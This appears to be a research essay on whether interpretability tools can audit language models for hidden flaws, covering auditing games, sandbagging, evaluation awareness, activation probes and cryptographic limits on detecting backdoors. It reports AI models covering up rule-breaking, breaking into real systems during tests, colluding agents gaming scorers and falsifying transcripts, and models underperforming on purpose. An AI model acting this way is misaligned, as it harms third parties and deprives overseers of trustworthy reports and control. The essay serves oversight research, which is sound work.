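Karvonen, Ong and colleagues avoided the problem in *Would This Change Your Answer* (August 2026) by studying things that models do without any special training. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that calls randomNum(10, 2). The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

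The researchers collected well over a thousand such tests for each of two models. Each test describes a behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and half the changes affect the behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the chance that the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The researchers knew the right answers because they had already made every change and counted the results.

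None of the three tools improved the predictions. With Gemma, every setting tested changed the AUROC (the chance that the predictor ranks a true claim above a false one) by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were much the same with predictors built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

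Karvonen and colleagues explain why auditing games are different. A planted flaw often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the task. If a model is writing an omelette recipe and the NLA mentions reward models, the auditor knows where to look. In the randomNum example, the cause of the mistake was already in the prompt. A tool that reports "parameter names" and "range of values" gives the predictor no new information, because both are in the conversation. The predictor needs to know how they are connected, but an NLA description explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims in which the change had an effect.

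The result has limits. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment and seeing the answer. This ruled out steering, and the researchers did not test gradient methods, the only white-box tools that reliably helped in Pando. The behaviours were also mostly visible in the conversation, and nothing suggests that the models were hiding them. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 is far more capable than the models it was studying, and may have understood their mistakes so well that the tools could add little. A developer auditing its most capable model has no stronger model to do the guessing.

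Karvonen and colleagues also question how often tools suggest explanations that nobody would have thought of. They took four cases in which an NLA had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour, including the one where Claude answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the cause the researchers had found was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the argument that only an NLA could have suggested these causes, though its descriptions can still help someone decide which guess is right.

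### Flaws that a model hides well

Questioning may have done well in tests like AuditBench because the models were bad at hiding their flaws. A more capable model that deliberately hid a flaw might answer every question without revealing it, and auditors would then have to look for it in the model's internals.

Some evidence suggests that they do. In Pando, false explanations made questioning the model useless but did not affect the gradient methods. In the original auditing game, the model was trained to conceal its aim, and the one team that relied on questioning failed to find it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI auditing agent caught all three and did not flag either of two harmless models, so present methods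 can evidently catch a model that makes no effort at concealment. Because the test covered a whole audit, it cannot show how much any one tool contributed.

But in AuditBench, the white-box tools gave the agent little or no advantage over questioning when models were better at concealment. The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and had been through the stronger training against confessing. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools made the agent less successful than it was with chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

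The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game on a different kind of concealment called sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the rest were harmless decoys. A blue team then had to tell them apart, and could question the models, read their internals or train them further.

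*Auditing games for sandbagging paper* reports that the red team won, with the blue team classifying only one of the five models correctly. Questioning and testing from outside failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Linear probes showed more promise, but the blue team could not simply trust their results, because behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could mislead the probes.

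Sparse autoencoders and probes designed to detect sandbagging looked even better, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team would have won with the same tools. With one blue team and no way to repeat a blind game, they could not estimate how often any method works. Still, questioning failed here because of the concealment itself, and access to the internals was not enough for the investigation to succeed.

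The planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activity, and that a flaw which emerged more diffusely could be harder to find. Both methods may therefore look better on model organisms than they would on a natural flaw, and the experiments don't show which method's performance would drop more. To find out, researchers would need a model that competently hides a flaw nobody planted, and they would need to know about the flaw already. If they had learned of it by questioning the model, it was not hidden well enough for the test, and if they had learned of it from the internals, white-box tools would already have found it before the comparison began.

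## What have these tools found in models that companies use and release?

In most of the cases that companies have published, someone first noticed the flaw in what a model wrote or did, and tools that read its internals then helped explain it. The main exceptions are a model's unwritten suspicions that it was being tested, and some rule-breaking during training that Anthropic found by searching activations. Researchers have no known answers to check against in a commercial model, so they have to verify each finding some other way, often only in part.

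### Wrong languages and wrong numbers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Readers couldn't tell why from the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) on five such conversations, each with a different wrong language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it. They also suggested that the model had taken faint and misleading cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. The Russian conversation mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne.

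This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with replies still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs learns to answer some English prompts in Russian. These malformed pairs are the best evidence, since anyone with the data can read them without trusting an NLA. But a developer could have searched the data for mismatched languages as soon as the first Russian reply appeared. Karvonen and colleagues showed that older models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

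The same audit covered a case in which a tool returned 492 and Opus 4.6 reported 491. The error is easy to find by comparing the two numbers, but it is harder to tell whether the model misread the result or knowingly replaced it. A developer would want to know which happened, because the two faults call for different fixes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the case with NLAs and also used it to discuss how NLA descriptions can contain invented details.

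Between July and November 2026, Anthropic published system cards (safety reports released with new models) for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. They describe a similar fault, in which a model reported tests it had never run. Here too, a log of the model's actions is enough to show that the report was false, though the model's internals can help explain why it made the report.

### Suspicions that a model does not write down

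Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, and the test would then provide little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80% it said that it might be in a test. The researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this awareness, partly by comparing sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" with versions that said "real" instead of "fictional". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between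 0 and 5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect.

So the score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. The researchers could not have measured that dependence this way without changing activations, but people who had read the model's answers already knew that it suspected a test. The result does not show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of scenarios.

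Anthropic looked for suspicions that Claude Mythos Preview had not stated, and found internal signs of them in about 29% of test transcripts. This is a better case for white-box access, because a person reading those transcripts would not have seen the suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report using NLAs to find unstated reasoning about grading in transcripts from the same model's training.

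Nobody can check the 29% against what the model "really" suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether NLA readings of evaluation awareness change in the expected direction. NLAs mentioned tests more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to make it more realistic. These are good reasons to think that the readings track something about evaluation. They do not fix the true rate, which depends on how often the detector errs. Suppose a detector finds the suspicion in a share s of the transcripts that contain it and falsely reports it in a share f of the rest. If the true rate is q, the measured rate m is

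m = sq + f(1 − q), so q = (m − f) / (s − f)

If m is 29% and s is 80%, the true rate is 32% when f is 5%, but only 15% when f is 20%. A fall in m after a rewrite is still informative if s and f stay the same, but the rewrite could change them too.

### Searching for trouble by activation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company monitored activations across many transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of the card, an automated system picked out transcripts in which certain sparse autoencoder features were in the top 1% of their range. The search found episodes of strategic manipulation and of getting around security restrictions. A feature that researchers had labelled as guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing became active as the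 model considered a questionable workaround for a file operation.

These episodes are among the clearest examples in favour of the third premise, because investigators used the activations to choose which transcripts to read. But a top-1% rule always flags something, even if the model has done nothing wrong. Given a million transcripts with one value each, it would flag 10,000 for a single feature. Someone then has to read them to find which contain real misconduct. Once a reader knows where to look, the misconduct is usually visible in the text, so a good enough text search might have found it too. The activations help here by narrowing down what to read, which is a considerable advantage when there is far more text than people can get through.

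The card also examines two occasions when the model covered up wrongdoing. In one it hid a workaround for its permissions, and in the other it hid that it had seen the correct answer to a problem. Anthropic found internal signs of concealment in such cases. A monitor of the model's behaviour could flag the cover-ups, but the internals added evidence about whether the model was representing its behaviour as concealment, which helps to tell a deliberate cover-up from carelessness. However, a feature's label is only a guess, and a feature labelled "concealment" could become active because the model is thinking about hiding something or because the text it is reading is about hiding things.

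### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's most thorough published investigation covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and later got into a security company's database.

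Anthropic found all four incidents by searching text. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. In August, its staff found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

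At first Anthropic took the models' written reasoning at face value. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and in July the company said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed this. It now thinks that the reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model said. To find out more, its researchers compared the model's statements under different conditions and also read its activations:

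| What the researchers measured in Mythos 5 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs that the model judged to come from real systems | 1% during the incident | 79% when separate copies saw each output alone |
| Answers admitting possible real-world harm | 13% when asked in the ordinary way | 27% when told that operators would not read the answer |
| Positions where activations resembled those before words such as "probably" | 8.2% in matched text | 11.6% in sentences that called the environment simulated |

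The first two rows use only text. The last uses the template lens, a tool that measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The difference in that row is about 34 more positions per thousand, a small effect compared with the first two.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at chosen points, edited it and ran the model again. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from going ahead by the original route. This is strong evidence that the model's stated belief in a simulation did not fully explain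 its behaviour. An investigator could obtain this evidence without seeing the model's activations, but would need permission to edit and rerun its past work, which ordinary users do not have.

NLAs gave a more direct hint. The model referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), an NLA description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. Anthropic calls such results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. A sceptic could reply that the page was real and looked like many real pages in the training data, so the NLA may have been describing the page and not a belief about it. Interpreting the 19% would require knowing how often NLAs produce such descriptions when a model has no doubts.

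Anthropic raises a similar difficulty with another result. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless, NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may just have summarised the text.

The researchers did have a comparison for an unreleased research model, which had attacked its target's neighbours on the network. In 210 answers, the model said that it would never proceed against real targets and then carried on. Ten of these answers gave a stable sign of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but this means less if there were few such answers. If they were only the 15 other answers to the same question, a rate of 10 in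 210 would produce no signs about half the time. Text again gave a clearer result, as the model at least partly admitted the bias every time the researchers questioned it about its reasoning.

Examining the model's internals made almost no difference in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

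Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, even though the company had been using interpretability in them since well before Mythos 5. One reason is that the company had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. A developer can read activations only on inputs that somebody runs, so white-box access only partly removes the problem of choosing test cases. The investigators also searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, unlike in the case of the wrong languages.

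### The July incident at OpenAI

In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, investigators had only text to work from. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with their full written reasoning. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much text, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

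Even so, the text showed agents openly discussing cheating and giving their reasons for joining the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running on these tests. An activation probe would also have had to be running to help.

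The incident also shows why investigators might want evidence from inside a model. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they studied how to alter them. METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Henry, METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Activations recorded at the time would have been a separate source of evidence if the agents could not also reach those records. Henry searched the METR and OpenAI reports for "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither word in either report. After the incident, even OpenAI's researchers could not query the main model involved, so as far as those reports show, nobody looked at its internals.

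OpenAI has since taken more interest in these tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, while staff tried to understand the breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and monitoring on site. Goodfire had by then published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and probes that detect it. The finding is directly relevant to the July incident, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in it, and probes have often lost accuracy on behaviour unlike their training data.

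### Probes on live traffic

Companies now run probes continuously as well as in investigations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use every layer of a model and read both the user's request and the reply, to catch help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and read only the request, to catch cyberattacks. Anthropic's system did well against people hired or invited to attack it, but known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against each method that Google DeepMind tried.

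An example shows why companies combine the two stages. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a probe as accurate as the one in the earlier example of deceptive replies would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the language model then confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 200 false ones would remain, and the language model would read only about 1% of the requests. But the five harmful requests that the probe missed would not reach the language model.

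Both systems look for misuse by people, and neither tests whether the model itself has an unwanted aim. Misuse is easier to look for because a company can write examples of harmful requests and train a probe on them. Here, white-box access provides a filter that uses less compute than having a language model read all the text, but this does not show that the probes catch requests such a model would have missed.

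OpenAI uses the same approach to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human staff. *Rogue AI Agents*, a forum post about monitoring, adds that the probes check every token a model produces. Even if a probe raised a false alarm on only one token in 100,000, independently each time, about 9.5% of harmless 10,000-token transcripts would contain at least one. The later layers exist partly to deal with these false alarms.

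Anthropic's incidents are an argument for such probes. When its researchers tested new monitors that read written reasoning, the monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real stakes. A probe reads activations rather than following an argument, so it might be harder to mislead in this way, though the activations could themselves reflect a mistaken belief. The NLA findings do not settle this, since they come from a transcript that people already knew was bad, and they do not show how many harmless transcripts would set off the same alarm. The text was still useful for monitoring, since Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

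The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". It also warned that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### When models write less of their reasoning

Text has been so useful in these cases partly because the models wrote down so much of their reasoning. That may be changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes, citing the model's system card, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A tester can measure this from outside by having the model answer without written reasoning and counting the correct answers. More of the model's work could therefore take place where a reader of transcripts cannot see it, though this does not mean that the model is hiding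 anything. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Another is the growing number of incidents to investigate. The team's main long-term aim used to be to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

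Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. Smith and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, a description that fits the models in the 2026 incidents. Both teams have put less weight on the complete understanding that would make the second premise true in its stronger sense, but they expect partial readings of a model's internals to become more necessary.

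## Can inspecting the weights be guaranteed to reveal a hidden flaw?

No, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can give some kinds of model a flaw that no fast procedure will find, even one that reads every weight. The weights determine what the model does on every input, so an auditor with unlimited time could find the flaw by trying them all. There are far too many inputs to try in practice, so a useful guarantee would need a much faster method.

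Cryptographers have studied the opposite task of giving someone a complete program while keeping a secret hidden inside it. They have proved that this is possible for some secrets, but nearly every attempt in working software has failed.

### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible. The lecture slides *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026) list two basic requirements: the obfuscator must run quickly, and the new program must give the same output as the old one on every input. Defining what the new code must hide is harder.

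In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues studied a very strong requirement, that the new code should reveal nothing a person could not also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. White-box access to such a program would be worth no more than black-box access. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs that share two long random numbers, a and b:

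C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if the program P outputs b when given a, and 0 otherwise

Anyone who has the code of both can give C's code to D, which then outputs 1. Scrambling C makes no difference, because D only runs it. Someone who can only query the programs would have to guess a. If a is 128 bits long, finding it at a billion guesses a second would take more than 10^21 years on average, and until then C looks like a program that always outputs 0. Barak and colleagues then merged C and D into a single program with the same property.

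For some programs, white-box access reveals more than black-box access, however thoroughly someone scrambles the code. But Barak and colleagues designed these programs for their proof, and scrambling may still hide the secrets of other programs.

They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It applies to two programs of the same size that behave identically, such as one that computes x + x and one that computes 2x. After iO, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of the two the obfuscated code came from. So if one program contains a secret and the other does the same job without it, the obfuscated code can't reveal the secret, because that would show which program it came from.

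For years, cryptographers kept breaking proposed constructions of iO. Many relied on new assumptions, some of which later failed, according to the Allen School (2020), the University of Washington's computer science school. Quanta Magazine (2020) reports that fewer and fewer researchers kept working on iO as the attacks continued. In August 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions. Their construction is far too slow for ordinary software, let alone a large language model. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of a project to make iO practical, lists 10% of the work as complete.

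### White-box cryptography

White-box cryptography is meant to keep a key secret from someone who has white-box access to the software using it. A film company, for example, may want an app on a viewer's own computer to decrypt films without letting the viewer copy the key. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the first designs in 2002, for AES and DES.

AES combines a byte of data x with a byte of key k and looks up the result in a public table S. A programmer can merge the two steps into one new table,

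T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

where ⊕ means adding the bits without carrying. The key byte no longer appears in the program, but it is easy to recover. The first entry of the new table is T(0) = S(k), and anyone can look that value up in S to find k. Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the inputs and outputs of each table in secret ways that the neighbouring tables undo. In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi recovered the key from their AES design in about 2^30 steps, compared with the 2^128 keys that an attacker without the code would have to search. Other designers published repaired versions over the following years, and cryptanalysts broke those as well.

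Joppe Bos and colleagues later found an attack that does not require understanding the program. The attacker runs the program on many known messages and records the values it reads from memory. For each of the 256 possible values of one key byte, the attacker calculates what a certain bit inside AES would be for each message, then checks whether anything in the recordings follows the same pattern. Usually only the right guess produces a match. AES-128 has 16 key bytes, so the attacker needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. The method resembles training a probe, except that it looks for a value AES is known to compute.

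Public contests have had similar results. In 2017 designers entered 94 programs with hidden AES keys, and attackers broke all of them, the strongest after 28 days. Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest ended, but Louis Goubin, Matthieu Rivain and Junwei Wang broke them the following year. In 2021 the designers had to hide keys for digital signatures, and no program lasted more than two days.

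This record is good evidence that people who can read and run a program usually defeat those who try to hide something in it. However, the attackers knew exactly what they were looking for and could test a guessed key by encrypting a message with it. An auditor looking for an unknown aim in a language model has neither advantage. The record also covers only published designs and contest entries, so it may leave out better designs that companies keep secret.

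### A game between an attacker and a defender

Suppose a program stores a one-way hash of a secret phrase and misbehaves whenever an input's hash matches it. A tester with black-box access would almost certainly never find the phrase. Someone reading the code could see the check but could not work out the phrase from the hash. They could still hash each input and block any that matched.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this last task, in which a defender with the complete description of a model must decide whether a given input is a backdoor trigger. The paper describes the task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as all neural networks with a particular architecture.

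1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f and a distribution D, which sets how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input from D, or f* with x*. The defender must say which it is.

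The defender never sees both f and f*, so it cannot compare them. Without the random trigger, defence could be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew x* from the start, f could be the function that outputs 1 on x*, and f* could be one that outputs 1 on some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was f or f*.

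With a random trigger, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Suppose each function answers "yes" to numbers at or above a cut-off and "no" to numbers below it. The VC dimension is 1, because any single number can get either label, but no cut-off gives "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5. If each function instead answers "yes" only between two cut-offs, the VC dimension is 2, because three increasing numbers can never get "yes", "no", "yes".

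Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of about

1 − (a constant) × dε

and never less than 1/2, which is what guessing achieves. The defender becomes nearly certain to win only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

If ε is larger than that, the attacker can take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely and give them random labels. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of x*. This changes one label in d, and the new labelling is as random as the original, so the defender can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

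If ε is small enough, the defender can draw random inputs, label them with the function it received, and use only those labels to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer. The samples must be large enough for good predictions but small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* differ. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs. If d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repeats the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 85%.

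A language model does much more than answer 0 or 1, so this comparison is only rough. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, which would make it more than a trillion for DeepSeek-V4. The guarantee would therefore cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in a trillion. A secret phrase of several random words could easily be that rare. More seriously, the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could use it on a large model.

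### Defenders with limited time

A faster defence is possible whenever an algorithm can efficiently learn the functions in the class, which means closely approximating any of them from random labelled examples in a reasonable time. The defender then uses that algorithm to make the predictions.

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, such as whether the third bit is 1, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If every input is equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives one input in 2^30. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf at least that deep.

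Suppose that f* may differ from f on at most one input in 2^60. If the trigger reached a leaf fewer than 30 tests deep in both trees, every other input with the same test results would also get two different answers, and those inputs would exceed the limit. The trigger's leaf must therefore be at least 30 tests deep in one of the trees. That tree is unlikely to be f, because the attacker chose f before the trigger was known. So the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches a leaf at least 30 tests deep.

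Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reached its answer. It is the closest thing in their results to what interpretability researchers hope to do with neural networks. An example by Thomas Read shows why it is difficult to extend to other functions. Read wrote two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one of their 2^n possible inputs. In the backdoored formula, each gate (a single AND or OR) receives every possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight on random data, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, but someone would first have to find that form.

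No efficient defence exists for general circuits, which are networks of logic gates, if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible and there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing at random, even if the backdoor affects only one input. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, flips one answer, and obfuscates the result. To notice the change, the defender would need to know the right answer, but obfuscation hides the key that determines it. A large enough neural network can imitate any circuit gate by gate, so the same attack works on neural networks in general.

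Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. As with the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, the decisive information is how the function was made.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even one that uses all the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

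Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The defender runs the model on random inputs, then combines its outputs with what is known about the correct answers to work out the answer for a suspicious input.

As a simple example, suppose the correct answer for a whole number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. The defender does not know the multiplier 3, but does know that adding the correct answers for two numbers gives the correct answer for their sum, ignoring multiples of 101. An attacker has altered the model so that it answers 0 for the input 20, where the correct answer is 60. The defender picks a random number, say 57, and asks the model about 20 + 57 = 77 and about 57. The model correctly answers 29 and 70. Subtracting 70 from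 29 gives −41, and adding 101 gives 60, the correct answer for 20.

Each of the two questions, taken separately, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that at least one of its two answers is wrong is at most 2ε, whichever input the attacker chose as the trigger. The defender can reduce this chance by repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

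Christiano and colleagues report that Goldwasser and colleagues have efficient methods of this kind for cases where the correct answers are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another mathematical class, Goldwasser and colleagues can build an entire clean model. These methods work however cleverly the attacker built the model, because they depend only on a pattern in the correct answers.

This method also needs no access to the model's internals. For these problems, asking the model well-chosen questions gives a guarantee that inspection cannot, which counts against the third premise. But nobody knows of a similar pattern in the correct behaviour of a language model, where, for example, the right reply to a request for medical advice is not the sum of the right replies to two random prompts.

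### The assumptions in December 2026

Several of these results depend on problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, and AI systems have recently overturned some such beliefs. The undetectable backdoor relies on a relative of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to find the numbers. Cryptographers often use versions whose equations have extra structure, because these need smaller keys.

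Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 works on some structured versions of LWE. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that we can no longer assume these versions are hard for quantum computers, but describes generic LWE as "apparently still standing". CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the results early, says that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) agrees that cryptography based on unstructured lattices is no weaker.

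Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 operations even at the lowest security level of the current standards. That reassures people who use encryption, but it would not be enough to preserve a theorem about efficient detection. Such a theorem concerns how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger, so an attack that is impractical at today's sizes can still disprove the assumption the theorem rests on. The undetectable backdoor is safe for now because it doesn't need the extra structure that the attack exploits.

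iO's position is less certain. One assumption behind the 2020 construction concerns elliptic curves, and Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a large quantum computer would break it. Ordinary computers might now threaten it too, if the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect elliptic curves. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) notes that the NSA still allows the larger curve P-384 during the transition to new standards. This may mean that longer keys restore security, in which case the assumption could survive, but an attack that stayed efficient as the curves grew would disprove it.

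Cryptographers have no equally well-founded replacement. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan write in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025) that all lattice-based candidates for iO rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which have failed. If iO turned out to be impossible, the proof of the theorem about general circuits would no longer hold, but defenders would still need a method for finding hidden flaws.

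OpenAI's AI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the disproof does not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. Cryptographers have already used the disproof to attack structured lattices slightly faster. The backdoor theorems do not require any problem to take fully exponential time, so the disproof alone does not contradict them.

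### Flaws that nobody planted

All the negative results above involve an adversary who picks a hard case, and typical cases may be much easier. RSA, for example, works because its users choose numbers that are hard to factor, but half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can see that 2 is a factor of those.

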